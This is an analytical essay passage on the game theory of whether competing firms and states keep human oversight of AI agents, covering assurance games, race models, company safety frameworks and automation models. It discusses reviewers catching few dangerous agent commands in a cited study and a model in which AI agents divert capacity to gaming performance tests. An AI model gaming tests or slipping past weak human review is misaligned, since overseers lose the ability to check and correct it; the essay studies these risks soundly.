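Other evidence of autonomy is available sooner. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and for swarms too large for human operators to coordinate. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone that can't receive remote commands was almost certainly autonomous, and one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large group of drones may be following preprogrammed routes. Kallenborn expects such checks to discourage the worst uses of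 autonomous weapons, but not to stop all use.

Even a perfect recording shows only that a person gave the command. Gubrud and Altmann recognize this problem. US military rules required a human operator to "select" targets, and they ask whether an operator shown a single suggested target could meet that requirement by just saying "Go". Under their own, much stricter standard, the commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. This is a good definition of real oversight, but it depends on the commander's thinking, which a video of hands on a console can't confirm.

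### What would work for firms

A bank's records could show whether its software suppliers still require human approval. Suppose each bank's own systems log every change that arrives from a supplier, and each change must match an earlier approval by a named person. A supplier that skipped the approval would leave a gap in the records, and the bank could find it quickly by checking every day.

Somebody would have to test the reviewers to find out whether their approvals mean anything. An auditor could slip harmless imitations of dangerous commands into the queue, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Ten would be enough to tell very good review from very bad. If a firm's staff catch 90% of such commands, they will catch at least seven out of ten about 99% of the time. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching at least seven is below one in ten thousand.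 The test works only if the staff don't know when it is happening, and a firm could still assign its best reviewers to whichever client runs such tests. Even so, the test measures how well reviewers catch dangerous commands, which a count of approvals doesn't.

Firms also have an advantage over armies because a client can write audits into the contract. States have to agree to inspections, and they often don't. According to AMC Insights (2026), an analysis from Uppsala University, nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and independent verification has been in decline for thirty years. However, Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though neither ban has any compliance measures. A likely reason is that breaking these bans brings little military advantage. In the payoff table, this means greed is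 weak, so a state has little reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they react in a fraction of the time a person needs.

No treaty on AI weapons is close. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a United Nations review conference in November 2026 failed to open negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to develop an instrument by consensus, with its content and legal status still undecided.

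### A data centre is easier to see

Katzke and Futerman are much more optimistic about an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think a state would struggle to keep such a project secret, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further evidence. Verification would not have to be perfect, because with their illustrative payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too.

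They base this on research into why arms control is rare. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. This is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and when the technology is not already widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project meets both conditions until someone completes it. They also conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because general-purpose AI meets neither condition.

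Human oversight looks more like the second case. Supervised and unsupervised agents run on the same computers and software, and firms and governments use them for all kinds of ordinary work. To prove that people check its agents, an organisation would have to show outsiders what the agents do, which may include its most sensitive business. Hashes reduce this problem until an inspector asks to see a recording.

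So a complete halt to superintelligence development may be easier to verify than an agreement to continue under human supervision, even though supervision would require less of each side. Katzke and Futerman qualify their optimism, however, because a superintelligence project would also be harder to detect if better algorithms reduced the computing power it needed or if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites.

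## Can rivals who prefer mutual restraint count on each other?

Rivals who prefer mutual restraint often can't count on each other. In an assurance game, both players prefer mutual oversight, but each keeps its own only if it is confident enough that the other will too. In most of the models below, restraint is more fragile when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme. Under moderate danger, a player loses little by dropping oversight when the other would have kept it, but loses a lot by being the only one to keep it.

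### How sure does a player have to be?

Take the two-player game again, with 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a disaster. It is an assurance game when the chance of disaster is above 10%. Let *q* be a player's estimate of the chance that its rival keeps oversight. Rearranging Askell and colleagues' condition shows that keeping oversight is the better bet when *q* is at least:

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

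| Chance of disaster | Loss from dropping if the rival keeps (R − T) | Loss from keeping if the rival drops (P − S) | Confidence needed to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 8.8 | 81% |
| 15% | 5 | 8.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 26% |

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between two equilibria like these. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain the reasoning. An outside observer knows that each player will respond sensibly to its belief about the other, but doesn't know that belief, so the observer treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. At a 12% risk, a player keeps oversight only if its belief is above 81%, so the observer gives each player a 19% chance of keeping it. A player that accepts this forecast should drop oversight, because 19%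 is below the 81% it needs. At a 20% risk, a player needs a belief above only 44%, so the forecast is 56% and both should keep oversight.

In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is the one that requires less than 50% confidence that the other player will choose the same. Here, oversight becomes risk-dominant when the risk exceeds about 18%. Between 10% and 18%, mutual oversight is an equilibrium and both players prefer it, but oversight is the riskier choice.

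When a player is unsure whether its rival will keep oversight, both the size of the disaster and the payoff from losing the race affect how confident it must be in the rival's restraint before restraining itself. A disaster twice as bad halves the confidence required, from 81% to 41% at a 12% risk, although the disaster's size made no difference to a player that was sure its rival had dropped oversight. A worse payoff from losing can make restraint too risky, even though it could not turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If losing is worth −30 instead of −10, a player facing a 20% risk needs 62% confidence, up from 44%.

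Players may not always choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked risk dominance below payoff dominance, the principle that players choose the equilibrium they all prefer. Payoff dominance would select mutual oversight at any risk above 10%. Van Damme and Carlsson are less confident in payoff dominance. They imagine a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would need to be 90% sure that the stranger will accept just to break even on average, and they think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

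Theories of this kind also differ for groups of more than two players. In the weakest-link game with competition, Harsanyi and Selten's rule favours full oversight between two players if each player's sacrifice is less than half the benefit of everyone keeping it. With eight players, the sacrifice must be less than about a fifth of that benefit. In Werner Güth's rival theory, the limit is one half for any number of players, which seems hard to reconcile with how large groups behaved in the Texas experiments.

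### How a few reckless rivals unravel restraint

So far, the confidence *q* has been an assumption. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, derive it from what players don't know about each other. In their model, two states decide whether to build new weapons. The payoffs have the same structure as those of the two software firms, where *g* is the business a firm gains by being the only one to drop oversight, *l* is the business it loses by being the only one to keep it, and *c* is the loss it expects from its own agents. In this version, each firm knows its own *c* but not its rival's.

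Suppose *g* = 0.1, *l* = 6, and each firm's *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. The 2% of firms with a *c* below 0.1 drop oversight whatever their rival does. The other 98% would keep it if they were sure their rival would. But if there is a 2% chance that their rival drops oversight, firms with a *c* below about 0.22 also do better to drop it, because the small chance of losing 6 outweighs the small loss from their own agents. That raises the share of firms that drop oversight to 4.4%. Firms that expect this see a greater risk in keeping oversight, so the share rises to 7.1%, 10.4% and 14.3%, and reaches 100% after 14 such steps.

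All of this reasoning happens before either firm acts. The only equilibrium is for both firms to drop oversight, even though each is 98% sure that the other would prefer to keep it.

Restraint unravels completely, however small *g* is, if *l* times the share of firms with losses below *c* is at least *c*, for every possible *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. The condition fails if firms with little to lose are rare enough. For example, if the share of firms with losses below *c* is (*c*/5)², and *g* is raised to 0.71 so that 2% of firms are again reckless, the unraveling stops at 3% of firms and the other 97% can keep oversight. Restraint therefore depends on how many firms are almost reckless, as well as how many are reckless.

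The process requires uncertainty on both sides. If everyone knows that one firm's loss from a disaster, *c*, is high enough, that firm has no hidden motive for others to fear and the process never starts. A firm could therefore help prevent the process by showing that it would lose that much, for instance by accepting liability that it can't escape through bankruptcy.

### When talk helps

It is not obvious that talking could help, because every firm wants its rival to keep oversight and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a simple code, in which firms with low losses say "hawk" and the others say "dove", cannot prevent the race. But a less obvious code can. It divides firms into three groups:

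- Firms with the lowest losses say "dove" and then drop oversight.
- Firms with slightly higher losses say "hawk".
- All other firms say "dove" and mean it.

If both firms say "hawk", both keep oversight. If they say different things, both drop it. If both say "dove", the sincere firms keep oversight and the insincere ones drop it to take advantage of them. Firms that say "hawk" end up in more races than if they said "dove", but they always know what their rival will do, and they value this certainty more than any other firms do. Their choice also leaves fewer nearly reckless firms among those that say "dove", which stops the unravelling.

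Applying their conditions to the example with equally likely losses gives these results:

| Firms that always drop oversight | Both keep it, without talk | Both keep it, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.02% | 0% | 93% |

Non-binding talk can do a great deal to help rivals who prefer mutual restraint keep human oversight, provided that truly reckless rivals are very rare. It would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would drop oversight whatever they had said.

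Sincere doves risk trusting a rival who will not keep an agreement, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no code of this kind can remove that risk. Their example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Britain thought trusting Hitler was a chance worth taking, but he never meant to respect the agreement. They suggest, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

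Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Both answers describe an assurance game, but a leader who planned to race would have strong reason to answer the same way.

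### How far do firms go before they stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leader is and disappears once both have stopped. The firms can keep earning money from what they have built after that.

Fudenberg and Koh bound how far the technology goes in any equilibrium when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop because the danger equals the proportional gain in profit from going further. The upper bound is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly believed the rival was about to stand still. That belief makes the firm overestimate what it can gain by continuing, so once even the overestimated gain no longer justifies the danger, neither firm goes further.

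One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how late rivals can stop. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as a firm develops its technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop at a level of about 1.0, by which point the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22%. If a lead of one unit brings 73% of the market, they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance is between 44% and 78%. In the calculated equilibrium, both firms do stop, but only at 3.5, where the chance is 78%.

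### How much trust does stopping require?

News of a stop may also be slow to reach the rival. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is constant at 1, so racing firms can expect to last one unit of time before a disaster. The discount rate is 0.1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. Both firms would stop immediately if each knew the other would. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. With an average delay of 15 units, the news has only a one-in-16 chance of arriving before a disaster. Even that chance makes stopping first worthwhile, because racing is so deadly and a lasting stop by both firms is worth about eight times as much as racing forever.

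Rational rivals can therefore manage with very slow news when the danger is extreme. But a firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose news takes two units of time on average, and let trust be the probability that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three zones:

| Trust | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They never stop, in any equilibrium |
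| 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race forever |
| Above 17% | They probably stop, and more trust makes this more likely |

In the middle zone, two rational firms can stop together on a date they both expect, but neither will stop first in the hope that the other follows. Above 17% trust, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

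These thresholds are low because racing in the example is close to suicidal. Firms need much more trust to stop when the race is less dangerous. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and rational firms stop only if trust is at least 44%.

In this example, somewhat faster news can also keep firms from stopping. At 8.3% trust, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, but neither stops if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

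Trust also can't prevent the disaster if one firm really is irrational. If each of the two firms has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one is irrational and never stops, and the disaster then happens whatever the other does. A firm that believes there is no danger would have the same effect.

The assumption that danger ends when development ends is doubtful for human oversight, since unsupervised agents remain dangerous after a firm stops improving them. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the case where danger stays at the level it has reached when development stops. A firm then has a reason to stop only if further progress would increase the danger, so a severe but constant danger doesn't restrain it. Firms that already face more danger may race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

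### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and the danger lasts until the advancing safety threshold catches up with the leading firm.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms' behaviour depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. With the earlier rates (2 for a firm's own capability, 1 for its rival's, and safety advancing at half of top speed), a firm that keeps pace with safety instead of racing gains half a unit less capability per unit of time. If its rival keeps racing, its profit grows more slowly by 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the rival also slows down, its profit grows more slowly by only (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. In return, the firm avoids the hazard.

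| Hazard | If one unit of time is a decade | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, each side does better by slowing down if its rival does the same, but not if the rival keeps racing, as in an assurance game. The cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at 90% of top speed, because slowing to match it then gives up much less speed.

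The hazard probably rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh account for this with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as the rising hazard does. For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for every unit of distance, the effective hazard is 0.9. A racing leader passes that level after about 0.28 units of time and then faces much greater danger, but the leader gives less weight to later events. More patient firms have a higher effective hazard in the same race, so they are more likely to pace.

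### The leader that waits

If one firm is ahead, it can wait at the safety threshold until its follower catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its whole advantage for a safe future. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3 and the leader is 0.1 units ahead. The leader does better by waiting than by racing only if the follower slows down once they are level. Relative to its current profit, the leader gets 0.345 by racing, 0.370 by waiting if the follower then slows down, and 0.340 by waiting if the follower races on.

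With the same figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader races rather than waits if it is more than about 0.29 units ahead. If a unit of time is a decade, that is a lead of about three years at full speed.

Delay can also end the firms' interest in restraint, even if both would gladly have kept pace with safety from the start. Suppose they are level with each other but already ahead of safety, so they would have to pause until it caught up. At a hazard of 0.9, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the same timescale. If it would take longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, because they would be in danger throughout the pause and earn less.

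### Why the threat of a race needs danger

Firms can also support restraint with a GRIM threat to race forever if either speeds up. The threat is credible up to the higher cutoff because, in that range, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat sustains restraint whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, although delays in noticing a rival's progress weaken it.

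When the hazard is low, the threat fails because the firms would choose the punishment anyway. Either firm can always race, and the worst that can happen is that the other races too. If a firm values that outcome more than pacing forever, no threat can deter it. At a discount rate of 5 instead of 3, racing is the only possible outcome from a level start on the safety threshold, whatever threats and promises the firms make.

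When the hazard is high, the threat is neither credible nor necessary. If the hazard is low for the firms but high for everyone else, better communication won't change the firms' minds, though liability might.

### If the safety threshold is what people can supervise

We can apply the model to human oversight by treating the safety threshold as the most capable system whose actions people can still check, stop or reverse in time. A firm that paces then uses only agents that its staff can supervise. A firm that races uses more capable ones, and the gap between what its agents can do and what its staff can supervise widens every year.

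This reading assumes that agents below the threshold are harmless. That is optimistic, since most of the testers who approved commands in Anthropic's study let a plainly dangerous one through. The reading also assumes that the ability to supervise improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, firms can train reviewers and build monitoring tools, and stronger AI may help people check AI. A firm that slows down and spends the savings on supervision could shorten the wait, which would make restraint more attractive than in the model.

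Capability and oversight are also separate choices. A firm can stop requiring approval for agents it has used safely for years, without any progress in capability, and the model cannot represent this. It also leaves out danger from the less advanced firm.

The reading helps explain why oversight might be hard to restore. If two suppliers have adopted agents that nobody can follow, they can restore oversight by waiting for supervision to catch up or by using weaker agents. The model allows only the first option. Suppliers of ordinary business software can usually also switch to weaker agents, which developers of the most advanced AI may not be able to do.

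### What companies have promised

AI companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When it announced this version in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause in particular.

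Such a clause states a company's best response in an assurance game, which is to keep its safeguards if the others keep theirs. It makes the company's behaviour easier to predict, but it also lets one careless developer lower the standards of the rest, much as a few reckless firms do in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The clause's conditions limit how far this can spread, but they also make it a weak deterrent, because a careless rival has little to fear from a response that must not increase the danger. The clause refers to releases, so it doesn't cover systems that a rival uses only internally.

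Later changes have been mixed. Cravath reported that Anthropic no longer commits to delaying certain dangerous work unilaterally if it lacks a significant lead, so its restraint too now depends partly on its rivals. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of how much oversight can burden a firm in a race.

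On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release. This is compatible with the 2025 text, which requires a halt only until the company has specified such safeguards. But the company that wants to proceed also decides what is adequate, so rivals can't infer much from the promise about when OpenAI would stop. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document a system's safety before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. If others could read that documentation, they would learn about risky work before it produced a product.

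### Coordinating without an illegal agreement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

An antitrust suit followed Amodei's September call for a slowdown and the support it drew from other company heads. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, but leaves each company free to slow down by itself, even after watching its rivals. In the high-danger case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm slows down without any agreement, so the law is no obstacle. In the middle case, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms need some way to settle on the same one. Talking is the obvious way and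 would help most here, but it also carries the most legal risk, because private talks between competitors about how fast to develop their products could become evidence against them.

A leader that waits for its follower could look suspicious too, because a company rarely gives up an advantage for nothing. A government rule would avoid the problem, since firms that obey the same law don't need to agree with one another. The legal risk of public promises is less clear. They might work because rivals learn from them what to expect, but a court might treat them as an invitation to collude for the same reason.

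OpenAI has since asked for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post by the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before taking AI past agreed limits, and the first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time.

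That last step could help rivals see how fast OpenAI is advancing, but not how well people supervise its systems. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. Until the companies settle both, none of them can tell whether a rival is already advancing faster than people can supervise its systems.

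## What changes when the choice is how much to hand over to AI?

Each task a firm hands over to AI saves it money, whether or not a rival is close behind. Most race models leave out this saving and assume that players give up safety only to win. In 2026, economists and computer scientists published several models of the handover itself, which can be used to test how far results about safety effort apply to human oversight.

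### Automating more than the firms would like

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and three numbers determine the choice:

- *s* is the saving per task, which is the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI.
- *l* is the spending that the whole industry loses per automated task, because the worker who used to do it has less money to spend.
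- *k* is how quickly automation gets harder. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once a firm has automated a share *x*, fitting AI to the next task costs *kx*.

Suppose a worker earns 1 per task and AI does the task for 0.4, so *s* is 0.6. If displaced workers recover 20% of their income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product, *l* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Let *k* be 1.

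All the firms sell at the same price, so they share the lost spending equally. A firm that automates one more task saves *s*, pays *kx* and loses only *l*/*N* in revenue. It therefore stops automating when the automated share of tasks reaches (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms decided together, they would count all of *l* and stop at (*s* − *l*)/*k*, which is 20%.

| Firms | Share each automates | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
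|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +0.020 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 56% | −0.045 |
| Very many | 60% | −0.060 |

With ten firms, every firm ends up poorer than if none had automated, and no firm can avoid this by holding back. Layoffs at the other nine reduce a firm's revenue but don't change what it gains by automating its own next task, so automating 56% of its tasks is its dominant strategy. If two firms can each automate either 20% or 40% of their tasks, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm's payoff is 0.04 if it alone automates 40% (T), 0.02 if both automate 20% (R), 0 if both automate 40% (P), and −0.02 if it alone automates 20% (S).

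If fitting AI to tasks costs nothing, each firm automates everything or nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the game is then a prisoner's dilemma when *l* is larger than *s* and there are more than *l*/*s* firms. In the example, *s* is larger than *l*, so all the firms would prefer full automation to none, and the game between two of them is a deadlock.

Partial agreements achieve little. If five of the ten firms coordinate, they cut the share of tasks they automate to 40%, while the other five stay at 56%. Even an agreement among all ten would be hard to keep, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and automation is hard to reverse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend taxing each automated task by the amount it costs the other firms. With ten firms, the tax is 0.36, which reduces automation to 20%.

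Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm has a second reason to automate, to take sales from its rivals. Firms therefore automate more, but these gains cancel out when they all do it, so the share of automation that is best for them jointly doesn't change. Customers get more for their money, but the profit calculation leaves out that benefit.

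So far this is a warning about incentives, not a description of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show up in profits, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

### When is lost control like lost demand?

The shared harm in this model is lost consumer demand. The model doesn't include loss of human control, and a firm could automate a task and still have someone check the result. To apply the formula to oversight, we have to let *x* be the share of consequential actions that nobody checks, and replace the lost spending with the expected damage from unchecked agents. Whether firms still face a prisoner's dilemma then depends on what the damage is like.

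Firms share the loss from reduced spending, so each bears less of it as their number grows. A failure of the payment network stops every firm's business, so adding firms doesn't dilute the harm to each. Suppose each unchecked task causes every firm 0.1 in expected damage. Each firm then leaves (0.6 − 0.1)/1 = 50% of its tasks unchecked, however many rivals it has. The best share for all *N* firms together is 0.6 − 0.1*N*, which falls as *N* grows because each unchecked task harms more firms. It is 40% for two firms and zero for six or more.

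The damage also has to be additive. Each layoff removes about as much spending as the one before, whereas a second dangerous system adds less to the chance of a disaster than the first did. Suppose each of two firms saves 18 by leaving its agents unchecked, a disaster costs each of them 100, and each unchecked system has an independent 20% chance of causing one. A firm that dropped oversight alone would raise the risk by 20 percentage points, at an expected cost to itself of 20, which is more than it would save, so it prefers to keep oversight. If its rival has already dropped oversight, the firm would raise the risk only from 20% to 36%, at an expected cost of 16, so it drops oversight too. Each firm gets 0 if both keep oversight, −2 if it alone drops it, −18 if both drop it, and −20 if only its rival does, which makes this an assurance game.

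Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that talking can't restrain automation, but a believable promise could be enough to restrain it if the shared harm is a disaster like this one.

Paying people to check AI's work would also reduce automation. Suppose checking costs 0.2 per automated task, all of it wages. The saving falls to 0.4, and because the reviewers spend half their pay on the industry's product, the lost spending falls to 0.3. Ten firms then automate 37% of their tasks instead of 56%, and the gap between how much they automate and what would be best for them jointly shrinks from 36 percentage points to 27. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do the same calculation for severance pay and find that it also narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

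### When the agents divert resources

In the layoff model, AI does the work it is given. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, drops this assumption. Each firm owns some AI capacity and leaves an agent to divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on performance tests without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner can't directly control the division. Pinter models the agent as maximising

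*m* × profit + ψ ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

where *b* is the capacity it diverts, ψ is the weight it gives to the score, and *b*₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops paying off. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the likelier is a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for this risk is *m*.

Falling wages limit diversion in this model. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since profit is part of what agents maximise, they divert less than they would have at the old wage.

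Shared risk weakens this restraint. More diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers *m* and therefore the value of useful work. The test score keeps its full value, because an agent can pass a test today even if a disaster eliminates the firm's income later. Diversion then becomes more attractive, which raises the risk again. This feedback would disappear if a disaster reduced the value of the score as much as it reduced profit.

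In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of a disaster is 14%. In the other, they divert about 87% and the chance is 99%. The agents and the technology are the same in both states, which differ only because agents expect different amounts of diversion from one another, as in an assurance game. Pinter also asked four AI models to estimate realistic values. Under all twelve central estimates, Pinter's model has only one state, in which agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. Because these estimates are AI models' guesses about AI agents, they show what Pinter's model implies under mild assumptions but provide very little evidence about real firms.

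Firms in this model aren't racing for a prize, but each is too small to affect the overall risk, so it ignores the harm its agents do to others. Similarly, when the layoff model has very many firms, each ignores the spending it destroys. As a result, firms usually install too much AI capacity. In one example they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for everyone. With two industries the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one can make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws diverted capacity back into useful work.

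### More checking, or fewer agents?

Owners in Pinter's model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers the weight ψ. More verification by all firms doesn't always make everyone better off, because each owner calculates the benefit at the current wage. When every firm verifies more, useful AI work expands and competition for the same workers raises wages. Useful AI work then earns less than the owners expected, and agents go back to diverting some of the capacity. Without shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With shared risk, each owner also ignores the protection that its checks give to other firms, so extra verification could raise or lower welfare.

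Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better. In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs 1.20 units of capacity and its agent diverts 0.44 of them. Suppose all firms raise verification from 0.81 to 0.91 on the model's scale and pay for it by installing about 0.05 fewer units. Useful capacity stays at roughly 0.75, because better control makes up for the smaller total. Diversion falls to about 0.39, and the chance of a disaster falls from 4.3% to about 3.8%. Raising verification without cutting capacity would also help in this example, but only about half as much.

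The result assumes that the firms have already chosen their best levels of capacity and verification, and that the feedback through shared risk is not too strong. It suggests that a rule about checking should also account for how many agents a firm runs. If the two software firms had to check more of their agents' work but could add as many agents as they liked, some of the benefit could disappear.

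### Why oversight may be hard to restore

People who stop doing a job get worse at it, and they may then be unable to check AI that does it for them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who does many similar tasks and delegates a share *p* of them to AI. The person's skill is θ and the AI's is *a*, both between 0 and 1. Over time they change at these rates:

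- Skill: θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]
- Delegation: κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The person learns from tasks done alone and forgets at speed Δ while delegating. The squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI each do the work. The person delegates more whenever the AI does the work better, and κ sets how fast this habit changes.

If *p* never changed, skill would settle at the same level from any starting point. Because *p* adapts, the person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything, depending on where they start. Both outcomes are stable. With the paper's usual values of *a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person exactly as skilled as the AI recovers full independence if they start by delegating less than a third of the work, and loses their skill altogether if they start above a third. Someone with a skill of 0.8 could safely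 start by delegating more than a third to that AI, but only 11% to an AI with a skill of 0.8.

A person less skilled than the AI can do better work with it at first and still end up doing worse than if they had never used it, so there may be little warning of the harm. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, the period of apparent gains can become much longer as the AI improves.

The same equations also describe a return to human work. If staff delegate everything and Δ = 2, their skill falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in 3.3 units of time. If the firm then withdraws the AI completely, they need 6.5 units to get back to 0.8. At first their error score is 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the AI, and they remain worse than the AI for the first third of the recovery.

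Huang and Vishnoi's model doesn't include competition between firms. If it did, a firm that restored human work while its rivals kept using AI would deliver worse results while its staff relearned the job. This would lower S in the payoff table, giving the firm more reason to fear acting alone than it had before anyone dropped oversight.

The values for learning and forgetting are illustrative, and total loss of skill is an extreme outcome. People may learn something by reading what AI produces. If they learn from it as fast as they forget, their skill settles at half of the AI's instead of at zero. Staff who review AI's work every day may also keep the skill of checking work while losing the skill of doing it.

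### Where oversight differs from safety effort

Human oversight can improve the work, unlike the precautions in the precipice model. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI system that succeeds at 65%. If the worker lets the AI attempt every task, catches 80% of its errors and redoes those tasks, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 86%. If customers value the better work more than the checking costs, a firm loses by dropping oversight whatever its rival does. The game is then a harmony game, in which firms keep oversight without needing an agreement.

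This commercial reason to keep oversight weakens as AI improves. If the AI succeeds at 99% of tasks, the same checking adds only 0.6 percentage points instead of 21. A rare disaster may still be just as bad, so better technology alone can move firms from harmony into an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a related finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that as AI gets more reliable, motivating people to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive.

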